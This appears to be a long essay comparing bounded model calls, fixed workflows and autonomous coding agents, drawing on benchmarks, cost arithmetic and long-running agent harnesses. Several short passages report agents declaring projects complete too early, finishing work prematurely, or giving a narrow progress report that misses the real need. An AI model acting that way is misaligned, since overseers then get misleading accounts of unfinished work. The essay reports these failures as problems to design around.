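The agents did slightly better on the later bugs when the earlier fixes were correct, so those bugs aren't harder in themselves. The three conditions gave almost the same result on the first bug, where there was no earlier work to inherit.

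The memory result is mildly encouraging for bounded calls, which also start without a record of earlier work. Six of the seven models scored within about two points of the same result with or without the earlier conversation, though GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8% with it. However, an agent starting a fresh conversation could still look through the files and run the code, which a bounded call cannot do.

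One way of managing context resembled bounded calls. The main agent described a change in words, and a separate model, usually a smaller one, edited the file. Even when the agent started from correct earlier fixes, this arrangement cut GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 61.8% to 36.2%. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 63.5%. Describing edits for another model to make may therefore reduce a strong model's accuracy very little, though the quality of the model that made the edits may also explain some of the difference between the two drops.

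### Failed fixes do most of the damage

Correct starting points made much less difference to whole chains. The agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from the developers' fixes, and in 17.0% when they started from their own. With the developers' fixes, each bug is a separate attempt from a correct state, so 20.0% is roughly what Peng and colleagues would predict by multiplying the success rates for individual steps. The residual is ln(20/17), or about 0.16, far below the 1.41 in their example.

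When an agent solves a whole chain, every fix it built on had passed its tests. The small residual therefore suggests that the agent's own passing work was nearly as good a base as the developers' work. This evidence comes mostly from the easier chains, because an agent will usually fail a chain with one very hard bug whichever base it starts from.

Most of the lost accuracy comes from chains in which an earlier fix failed. When the agents built on their own work, they solved the third bug in about 22% of chains, including about 17% in which they had also solved the first two. In the remaining 5% or so, they solved it after an earlier fix had failed. At least 65% of chains contained an earlier failure, so the agents solved the third bug at most about 8% of the time after one, compared with 65% of the time when they started from correct code.

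The scoring may exaggerate this. At each step, the agent must keep certain old tests passing, and the list of tests comes from a history in which the developers had already fixed the earlier bugs. A correct fix for the third bug could therefore count as a failure if the first bug is still there.

Even so, a developer who checks work between steps should probably focus most on noticing failed steps, because polishing a result that already works seems to add little.

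But the failure may be hard to notice. Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs, and found that in 318 of them the same system had solved the bug when it started from correct code. Some of these would be due to chance, since a model that solves a bug on half its attempts will sometimes succeed in one condition and fail in the other. Where the researchers could trace the problem to a single file, the earlier fix had changed too little in about nine of ten cases. In one chain from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers' fix had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A test for a later bug then failed because the changes to the other three files were missing.

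### How much of the gap a person could close

The gap between the two conditions is roughly the most that a person could gain by giving these agents correct starting points, without retries. Neither benchmark measures the gain from splitting the work, because the agent gets the same breakdown whether it starts from correct code or its own. SWE-Milestone's scheduler hands out milestones with written specifications, and ChainSWE presents one bug report at a time. Measuring the gain from splitting would require another condition, in which the agent received all the work as one job.

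A person is also unlikely to supply starting points as good as the ones in these tests, which come from finished projects. A developer who compared the agent's two-file MONAI fix with the bug report might well have approved it, without knowing which later bug would need the other three changes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports. In SWE-Milestone, a model drafted the specifications from the developers' finished code and adjusted them to match the tests before experts reviewed them. If the library's wish list were one of these milestones, the starting code would already treat the two editions of *Middlemarch* as one book.

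In both benchmarks, an agent carries out each stage. In ChainSWE the agent has up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug, and it can search the code and test its ideas. A short call would do worse on the same bug unless someone found the relevant code and pasted it in. These results are therefore better evidence for checking an agent's work at intervals than for replacing the agent with short calls.

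The choice of tasks probably also widens the gap. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had solved more than half the bugs from correct code. This removed many bugs that agents can't solve whether or not they start from correct code. Both benchmarks also favour changes that depend on one another, so early mistakes have more ways to spread.

Closing the gap could take people considerable work. Agents that start from the developers' fixes still fail on about 41% of the bugs, or 1.2 in a chain of three. A person would have to fix those by hand, or get a new attempt to succeed, to give the agent a correct starting point for the next bug. An agent that works through the chain alone leaves about 1.9 bugs unsolved, so checking and correcting after every step saves at most about two-thirds of a fix per chain and requires two extra interruptions. That is worthwhile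 if a fix takes an hour and a check takes five minutes, but not if a check takes nearly as long as a fix.

Agents can also fail often when they don't inherit their own earlier mistakes. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of changing terminal tasks, software projects and user preferences. Each software step starts from a project that already contains the reference solutions to the earlier steps, and each terminal task has its own prepared environment. Average accuracy across the three areas was still only 39.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with ChainSWE's because it includes the preference questions, which test memory of long conversations.

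### Problems with ready-made subtasks

SciCode, a set of research programming problems written by scientists, comes closer to a person directing short model calls. The scientists divided each problem into subproblems. For each one, the model receives the instructions and the code from earlier subproblems, then writes the next piece of code. In the standard setup, the model wrote that earlier code itself, and nobody corrects it between steps. According to Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode*, there are 65 main problems, and a model must solve every subproblem to solve the main one.

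The early results were poor, as SciCode's *Leaderboard* shows:

| Model | Subproblems solved | Main problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 1.5% |

These scores mean that, of the 65 problems, o1-preview solved five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet three and GPT-4o one. Having a human break down the problems did not make up for a model's inability to do the individual steps. Subproblem scores were also a poor guide to how many whole problems a model would solve, since o1-preview solved five times as many as GPT-4o with only a slightly higher subproblem score.

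Both columns come from the setup in which scientists had already divided the problems, so they don't compare results with and without human help. The columns differ both because a main problem needs several correct answers and because wrong code from one subproblem can cause errors in the next.

More recent scores use easier rules. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing company Artificial Analysis reports only the share of subproblems solved and gives models background that scientists wrote for each problem. Epoch AI republishes those scores. The background can include much of the work needed to solve a problem. Berkeley Lab, which also includes it in its tests, describes it as a detailed account of the mathematics and theory behind a problem and says it gives small models a better chance. A higher score under these rules doesn't necessarily mean that a model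 can now complete more of the original problems, so it isn't directly comparable with o1-preview's 28.5%.

Artificial Analysis dropped SciCode from its main index in version 5.0. The index now includes AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks. The model does each task in a separate run, and later tasks may include the same reference versions of earlier work for every model. This prevents a bad analysis in week one from lowering the score for week three, but it also means that a good score doesn't show whether the model could have completed the project using its own earlier work.

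Other benchmarks use subtasks only for grading. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided 46 long computer tasks into graded parts but gave the agents only the overall instructions. Across 17 models, 6.4% of runs passed by earning at least 95% of the available credit, and another 62.8% made partial progress. Ninety runs earned between 75% and 95%, nearly twice as many as passed.

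A person who took over one of those 90 runs might have been able to finish it with a few corrections, which would take much less human time than directing every step. But most of the credit came from hidden tests, so the person would first have to find out what was wrong. The runs also lasted, on average, almost as long as their 90-minute limit allowed, so some agents may have needed more time rather than a person's help.

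Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions, allows a more direct comparison. Researchers can give an agent a whole problem or lead it through a series of smaller questions, written for that problem by people who already knew the solution. But an agent asked which file contains the weakness learns that the weakness is in a file, so any improvement would come partly from the hints.

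## Fixed plans and plans that change with the results

Cybench's guiding questions came from people who already knew the solutions, so their plans were sure to work. A developer who splits up a new project has to write the plan first, and some of the results will show that it is wrong. An agent can then try something else. With bounded calls, the developer has to respond, while a workflow keeps following the original plan unless its developer foresaw the problem.

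### A slow page

Suppose the library's wish list feature is finished, but some members complain that their lists take twelve seconds to load. The developer suspects a slow database search and plans four model calls: find the search in the code, add an index to speed it up, write a timing test, and update the documentation.

The first call might show that each search is fast but the page runs one for every book on the list. The next step should then combine the searches instead of adding an index. The developer rewrites one specification in a few minutes, and the rest of the plan still works.

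The developer might find instead that the page spends eleven of its twelve seconds waiting for cover pictures from a publisher's website. Most of the plan would then be useless. They would have to decide where to store copies of the covers and how often to update them, work out what depends on what, and write new specifications, which could take an hour.

Or the slow lists might all belong to teachers, who have saved 2,000 books each because they use the wish list to order books for their schools. They need an order form more than a faster page. That changes the goal, and somebody at the library has to decide whether to build the form. An agent that found this out should stop and ask, so using one would save little time here. The agent might also fail to notice that the teachers need a form, and report only that a list of 2,000 books now loads in one second.

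Long plans usually have to change partway through unless surprises are very rare. If each result has an independent 5% chance of overturning the rest of the plan, a ten-step plan reaches its last step unchanged 63% of the time, and a hundred-step plan less than 1% of the time. Someone who runs a workflow on thousands of small jobs may accept losing a third of them, but on a single large project, somebody has to revise the plan.

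### How people use plans

*Plans and Situated Actions*, a thesis by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) that became a widely read book in 1987, begins with two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, the navigator changes the plan before acting. A navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars as they change. This navigator can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe the course.

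Suchman argued that all purposeful action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however carefully people plan it. Plans have to be vague because people can't foresee the circumstances they will act in. Afterwards, people describe what they did as though they had followed the plan, and leave out the improvising.

Her evidence came from filming pairs of people as they used a large photocopier for the first time. The designers of its computerised help system had treated using the machine as carrying out a plan. The system could register only a few of the users' actions, such as pressing a button, so it often couldn't detect when they had misunderstood an instruction. As a close study of one machine from the 1980s, her work shows how a plan can fail without anyone noticing, but not how often plans fail.

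Suchman thought plans had a use, and compared them to maps, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain itself. A bounded call has only the plan and whatever information the developer has put in the prompt, whereas an agent can look for what the plan leaves out.

A study closer to software, *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018), followed 22 online workers in six teams, each of which used a workflow to pursue a complex web development goal. From activity records, chat logs, survey answers and the work itself, the researchers found that the workflows helped people coordinate but in many cases seriously hindered changes that the work needed. They concluded that complex work requires open-ended adaptation, which a workflow can't specify beforehand. All six teams used workflows, so the study can't show how much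 better they would have done without one.

Designers of model workflows have borrowed heavily from this kind of work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to set out design choices that apply to both crowds and chains of model calls. But a worker who spots a flaw in the plan can raise it in the team chat, whereas a model's warning is lost if the script copies only the code from its answer into the next call.

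### Fixing bugs in a fixed order

Bug fixing is a good task for comparing workflows with agents, because researchers can give both the same bugs and score them with the same hidden tests. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether autonomous agents were necessary. Their system, Agentless, takes every bug report through the same three stages: locate, repair and validate.

To locate the bug, the model first reads the bug report and a list of the project's files, and a text-similarity search adds more candidate files. The three most likely files move to the next step, where the model reads an outline of them and picks the relevant functions and classes. It then reads the code of those functions and classes and picks the places to edit. It does this last step four times. In the repair stage, it writes ten possible edits for each of the four answers, or 40 in all.

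For validation, the model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. Ordinary code runs them on the faulty program, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. The code then tries the 40 edits, keeps those that break the fewest existing tests, and gives priority to those that pass the new test. It submits the edit that occurs most often, so the model never decides what to do next.

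Agentless solved 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs from Python projects, for an average of $0.70 per bug. The open-source agent SWE-agent, using the same model, GPT-4o, solved 55 for an average of $2.53 per bug. No open-source agent beat Agentless, although the best closed-source product solved 129. Xia and colleagues thought agents did poorly because they could take 30 or 40 turns on a bug, and models of the time were bad at detecting when an early mistake was causing later ones.

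The drawback is that the process never returns to an earlier step. All 40 edits depend on one choice of three files, and voting among the edits can't correct that choice. Only about 70% of the submitted edits changed all the files that the real developers had changed. *PatchPilot* (2025), which describes a rival system, points out that Agentless can't revise its diagnosis when the edits fail validation.

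Its validation was also unreliable. In 213 of the 300 cases, the model produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of those tests passed when run on the developers' actual fix. A step that sent a fix back whenever the new test failed would therefore often have rejected correct fixes.

### Better models favoured agents

The lead didn't last. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people have checked for clear descriptions and fair tests:

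| Model | Agentless | Open-source agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% to 38.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 33.6% to 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none listed | 64.9% to 72.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | none listed | 82.6% |

With GPT-4o, the fixed order scored far higher than SWE-agent but only slightly higher than AutoCodeRover, a more structured agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of these agents scored slightly higher than the fixed order. So did PatchPilot, at 53.6%, which keeps a structured order but adds a step for refining failed fixes. GPT-5.5 got its score in mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that leaves nearly every decision to the model.

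The table shows that a strong model no longer needs people to lay out the stages of a bug fix. It doesn't show that fixed plans stopped working, because it has no score for GPT-5.5 in Agentless, and that score might also be high. The scores also come from different teams with different settings. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the model Kimi K3 was solving between 96.0% and 97.7% of 642 tasks in three agent programs. With scores that high, no plan could improve results much on this kind of task.

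Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, came closer to a fair comparison by training one model to work in both ways. The model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified in a workflow similar to Agentless, and 48.6% as an agent after further training on 5,016 recordings of an agent at work. But the workflow wrote 40 edits and 40 tests for each bug, while the agent had one attempt. With one edit and one test, the workflow solved 48.0%, almost the same as the agent.

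The agent had more room to improve. It found at least one correct fix for 74.0% of the bugs in ten attempts, while the workflow needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. Achieving those rates in practice requires recognising the correct fix, which the workflow's own tests often failed to do.

Yang and colleagues also measured roughly how much the agent gained by responding to results. They ran it three times on each of the 500 bugs and checked its work when it finished its first fix, before it had rerun any tests. At that point 605 of the 1,500 fixes were correct, compared with 718 by the end of the runs. Most of the agent's successes therefore needed no change of plan. Testing and revising raised the success rate from about 40% to 48%, although part of that gain may come from writing the tests.

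Fixed stages remain useful for training because each stage is a single question whose answer a computer can check. Kimi-Dev was trained on the stages first and then as an agent. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes another model that used a simplified version of Agentless, with reinforcement learning concentrated on the repair stage.

### Planning only when something fails

A system can also add detail to its plan only where a step fails. In *ADaPT* (2023), Archiki Prasad and colleagues had a model attempt the whole task first. If it failed, another call split the task into a few shorter ones. The system then tried each of these, and split any that failed in the same way. Its success rate was higher than those of rival methods by up to 28 percentage points on simulated household chores, 27 on an online shopping test, and 33 on a crafting game. The rivals included an agent that never split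 the task and a system that wrote its whole plan at the start.

The tasks were small, the models are now old, and the system relied on the model to judge whether it had succeeded. The experiment supports waiting for a failure before splitting a task, but because an agent carried out each piece, it provides little evidence about how well short calls would do. A developer who uses bounded calls could still start with large pieces and split only those that fail, provided that failures are easy to notice.

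Research is less predictable than household chores. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI built the first version of its AI Scientist to produce machine-learning papers. People supplied a template with working code for a small experiment, and the system proposed variations, ran them and wrote up the results. The second version, in 2025, worked without templates. It ran many versions of an experiment, tried to repair those that crashed, and used the most promising ones as starting points for more. People still fixed the broad stages in advance, from a first investigation to tests of which components mattered.

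Sakana submitted three of the second version's papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. But the company warned users that the new version didn't necessarily write better papers than the old one. Where a good template existed, the old version succeeded more often. Searching let the new version work on subjects that had no template, but made it less reliable.

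### A score in place of a planner

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, shows how much short model calls can achieve in a fixed loop. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores it. Ordinary code then puts some of the best programs so far, with their scores, into a prompt. A model suggests a change, the scoring program tests it, and good results go into the collection used for later prompts, so no call needs a memory of the previous one.

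AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

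This is stronger evidence for short calls than the million moves in the Towers of Hanoi, because nobody gave the model the solution. Each prompt contains the programs that have done best so far, so earlier results affect what the model tries next. But the loop needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly and that is unlikely to be misleading. If the developer used the loading time of the library's page as the score, the loop might produce a list that loads very quickly, but it would never suggest an order form, because the score doesn't reward one.

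### Accuracy and cost

In *Building Effective Agents* (December 2024), Anthropic advises using the simplest arrangement that works, which is often a single well-prepared call. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path. It also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still tells developers to start with workflows.

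Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, tested this choice on 19 tasks. For each one they wrote a fixed workflow by hand, then gave the same tools to an agent that chose its own steps. They used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, throughout. The workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate, though results varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Accuracy: workflow | Accuracy: agent | Accuracy: one call, no tools | Cost per 100: workflow | Cost per 100: agent |
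|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports | 75% | 32% | 62% | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Medical records tasks | 87% | 69% | 0% | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Puzzles about dates | 84% | 93% | 52% | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Questions on a table of penguins | 63% | 72% | 93% | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| Naming geometric shapes | 30% | 35% | 53% | $0.63 | $2.40 |

The workflow's largest lead was on the financial questions. The agent did somewhat better on the three sets of puzzles but cost about three or four times as much. On the penguin and shape tasks, a single plain model call beat both.

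These costs don't include the time people spent building the workflows. Each of the nine authors spent about six weeks on one to three of the tasks, alongside other work on the project. The financial workflow saves 83 cents per 100 questions, so at $60 an hour, it has to answer about 7,200 questions to recover the cost of one hour spent building it. The better accuracy may be worth far more than those savings, but the workflow still has to run many times to repay the work, and most large projects happen only once.

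An agent can also be a poor choice for a piece of work that somebody has already defined. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a test in which models wrote individual methods for Django, a Python web framework. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for agent work scored 66.6 when it answered directly, without an agent program. As an agent, it scored 39.6 with ten steps and 63.5 with 75, still slightly below its direct score.

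*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) found the opposite for faults in computer networks. Agents repaired configurations better than a single call did with every model tested, and they caused fewer new faults. Weaker open models gained the most. The agents probably did better because they could look through the configuration files as they worked, and one file often shows which to read next. The paper compared them with a single call, though, and a good workflow might have closed some of the gap.

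Developers can also set only the most important steps in advance. *XFlow* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent follow set rules but leaves other decisions to it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 79.8%. That is about 12 more bugs fixed out of 500, a gain small enough that it could be partly luck. A separate planner may add even less when the model is strong. In the business software tests of *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a planner helped weaker models modestly at extra cost, but Claude Opus 4.6 was almost equally accurate with or without one. This fits the claim that better models make some structure unnecessary.

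### When a fixed plan is enough

Fixed plans most clearly suit tasks that go through the same stages every time. In customs classification, for example, an official has to place every product in a chapter of the tariff, then under a heading, then under a subheading. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) uses these levels as its stages and allows checking and correction only within each one. A surprising answer at one stage changes the input to the next call, but the calls still run in the same order.

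A fixed plan can also work when nobody knows in advance how to solve the task, if attempts are cheap and a computer can reliably tell good results from bad. AlphaEvolve meets both conditions. Agentless met the first but only partly met the second, because many of its tests rejected correct fixes. When the checks are unreliable, more attempts produce more plausible wrong answers that somebody has to sort through.

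A fixed plan also requires the goal to stay the same. A script can repeat a failed step or choose among branches its author listed, but it can't allow for a need its author didn't anticipate, such as the teachers' need for an order form. That matters less for a task that thousands of people have done before, because somebody has probably already found out what the task is for.

Only parts of most large software projects meet these conditions. Fixing the slow page doesn't meet them at first, because each finding determines where to look next, so the developer would do better to investigate by hand or give the diagnosis to an agent. Once the developer knows that the covers cause the delay, the remaining work is much more predictable: storing the pictures, changing the page to use them, and timing it again. Short calls could do all of that in a fixed order.

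## What is lost between calls and the cost of restoring it

A call to store the library's cover pictures starts with only what the developer puts in its context. By then the developer has read six files and found that shrinking the pictures barely helped. They have also decided to delete each copy after a week, because the publisher's licence requires it, and they know that the library's programs keep all stored files in one folder. An agent that had done the same investigation would still have most of this in its history.

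### What a fresh call lacks

| What is missing | How to restore it | What makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Files already read | Paste them in | Somebody has to know which ones matter |
| Approaches that failed | Log each failure in a line or two | The cause of the failure may be unclear |
| Reasons for decisions | Write a sentence beside each decision | A reason can seem too obvious to record |
| Conventions | Write them down once and include them in every call | People follow some conventions without noticing |

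Known conventions take the least work to restore, because one page can serve every call. Failures are easy to record when they happen, but a developer who waits a month may have to repeat the experiment to remember what went wrong. Copying files takes seconds, but choosing which ones to copy takes much longer.

Reasons are harder to restore, because the developer can't tell in advance which ones a later call will need. If a later call to speed up the page leaves out the licence rule, the model might write code that keeps the pictures forever and still passes every test. Cognition's argument about unstated decisions applies here too. The developer could avoid choosing by pasting the whole history into every call, but that costs more and can make the answers worse.

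### The token cost of a hundred steps

Suppose every call needs 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of answers and test results to the history. If each call gets the full history, *n* calls read a total of

$$5000\,n+2000\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens, which is 10.4 million for a hundred calls. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, because each call rereads everything before it.

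One alternative is for the model to replace the history with a 3,000-token summary every ten steps. Another is to give each call the instructions and 10,000 tokens of files chosen for that step. Suppose the model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

Prompt caching changes the comparison because the provider stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. The costs below assume that reused tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price. They include writing the summaries but not the hundred answers, which cost the same either way.

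| Each call gets | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 10.4 million | $31.20 | $3.70 |
| A summary and the steps since | 1.9 million | $6.20 | $1.60 |
| Selected files | 1.5 million | $4.50 | $3.20 |

Caching helps most when each call sends the full history, because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds to the end. When the selected files change from call to call, the provider can reuse only the instructions. With caching, selecting files instead of sending the full history saves 50 cents over the whole job, but a developer paid $60 an hour who spent one minute choosing files for each call would add $100 to the bill.

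People working by hand may not get the lower price. If the provider deletes the stored computation after five minutes, a developer who spends 14 minutes between calls, as in the wish list example, pays the full $31.20. That is still much less than the cost of choosing the files by hand.

For a longer job of a thousand steps, sending the full history with every call would cost about $3,000 without caching and $300 with it. The last call would have to read two million tokens, and some current models accept about one million, so agents on very long projects also have to drop or summarise part of their history.

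### Why keeping everything can hurt

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a simple task that could run for any number of turns. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

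To find out why models become less accurate over long tasks, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. At turn 100, models did worse than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

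One model, Gemma 3 12B, stayed accurate for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, though this works only because each step needs nothing except the latest total. Reasoning before each answer helped even more. Qwen3 models that did this were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well, because they made mistakes while checking and filled their context sooner.

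Self-conditioning may also matter in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled it. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively whether a step is correct.

Their results also give developers a reason to make each call longer. When GPT-5 could reason first, it added up 2,176 numbers in a single call with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who uses fewer, longer calls has less context to restore.

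A conversation history can also lower a model's performance when the instructions arrive gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested this with 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. A simulated user revealed each instruction in pieces, at most one per turn. Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at the start. The models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer even after the user had supplied the real details.

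The researchers also tried restating the earlier turns. These are the average scores of two models on four kinds of task:

| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
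| One piece per turn, with all the pieces restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second and last rows show the benefit of starting a new conversation. In both, the model had all the pieces in one message, but in the last row it also had the earlier conversation, including its own answers. With that conversation, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o mini 18 points lower.

Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to collect their instructions into one prompt and start a new conversation, though they admit this is cumbersome. A developer who writes a full specification for every bounded call already does this. The advice matters less when the parts of a job are independent. When the researchers had models translate a document two sentences at a time, scores didn't fall, because new sentences didn't change the translation of the earlier ones.

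The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Models in this study had to work with missing information, whereas the running-total task gave them all the information they needed at every turn. The reasoning models wrote longer answers, which tended to contain more assumptions.

Irrelevant text can also make a model less accurate. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple questions, keeping the questions the same while adding unrelated text. The models became less reliable as the input grew, and they did worse still when the text contained near misses. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the text also included advice from a college professor. A project's history is full of near misses, such as an abandoned version of the server code that resembles the current one. Chroma makes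 software that finds relevant text for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

### Newer models

These three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models seem to manage long histories better. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached what it treated as its context limit, and that summarising the history didn't fully fix this. Anthropic therefore cleared the context between sessions and gave a fresh agent a written handover. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so Anthropic ran a whole build as one session with automatic summaries. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped making the agent build one feature at a time. This is a developer's account of a few builds, so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

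The content of the history still seems to matter. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models played repeated games that reward cooperation. Replacing the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation restored much of the models' cooperative behaviour. But ChainSWE found that keeping the earlier conversation barely changed average accuracy.

### Agents that restart from files

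When a project is too long for one context, developers often restart the agent with an empty history and let it recover the state of the work from files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift. According to ZenML, agents without a proper handover left features unfinished, redid work, or declared the project complete too early.

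In Anthropic's solution, the first session writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features. Each later session reads the progress file and the record of past changes, builds one feature, tests it in a browser, and marks it as passing. Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* explains that the agent may change only the pass marks in the feature list. This keeps later sessions from rewriting the goals.

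*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger project that used a similar method. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, though it depends on an existing compiler for one part of the work on x86 processors. The agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which started without any memory of the others. They kept track of the work through progress files, notes on failed approaches, and small files that showed which tasks other agents had taken.

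The project used two billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. An average session read about a million tokens and cost $10, and the agents read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote. Some of that reading was needed because the agents started afresh each session, since Carlini reports that they spent significant time orienting themselves.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Good notes couldn't replace the tests. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks on every change. He still couldn't fix some limitations, though he tried hard.

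In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to rebuild ten Linux utility programs from their manuals. Agents turned each manual into a checklist, a set of tests and a written design. A main agent then handed checklist items to fresh agents, giving each only the instructions and code it needed. Where the manual was ambiguous, a person decided what the program should do, and the decision went into the written plan. When the researchers fed the programs random input, the new versions were typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones, though more likely to hang. The study doesn't compare fresh agents with a single agent that kept its history. It also started from detailed manuals, which the library's developer doesn't have.

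Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, measured the effect of splitting more directly. Their system divides everyday office and research tasks into at most six subtasks. Each subtask receives the short answers and files from earlier ones, without the full record of how the agent produced them. When the researchers turned off the system's memory, the context overflowed or the agent lost track of the work, and it couldn't complete the tasks. With memory on, they tested the system on 104 tasks:

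| Version | Score out of 100 | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting, no final check | 77.1 | 27.6 |
| Splitting only | 80.4 | 38.1 |
| Final check and repair only | 80.4 | 29.7 |
| Both | 82.1 | 53.6 |

Splitting the work improved the score no more than checking the finished product did, and it added five times as many minutes. The differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

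### Choosing and correcting the notes

More notes don't always help, because a later step may pick up the wrong ones. In *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents save lessons from earlier bugs. Looking up lessons from whole bugs with similar descriptions raised the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified by only about half a percentage point, while looking up lessons from the same kind of step, such as reproducing a bug or editing code, raised it by 4.7 points. In the researchers' example, two bug reports about a login page look alike, but one concerns a button and the other a timeout. A lesson about the button would be useless for the timeout but might help with editing a search bar. Matching lessons by step helped the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4, the least, raising its success rate by 2.3 points.

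Notes can also go out of date. After fixing the *Middlemarch* problem, the developer may still have one note that the wish list stores edition numbers and another that it stores one number per book. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatticeMind* that an ordinary summary can lose the reason for trusting a fact, or which older claim it replaced. Their system labels each note as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. On 75 questions with conflicting sources, it answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single model that read all the evidence at once. Its results on planning tasks were mixed. A developer who remembers that the old notes exist can get some of the same benefit by crossing them out.

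### When a person has to restore the context

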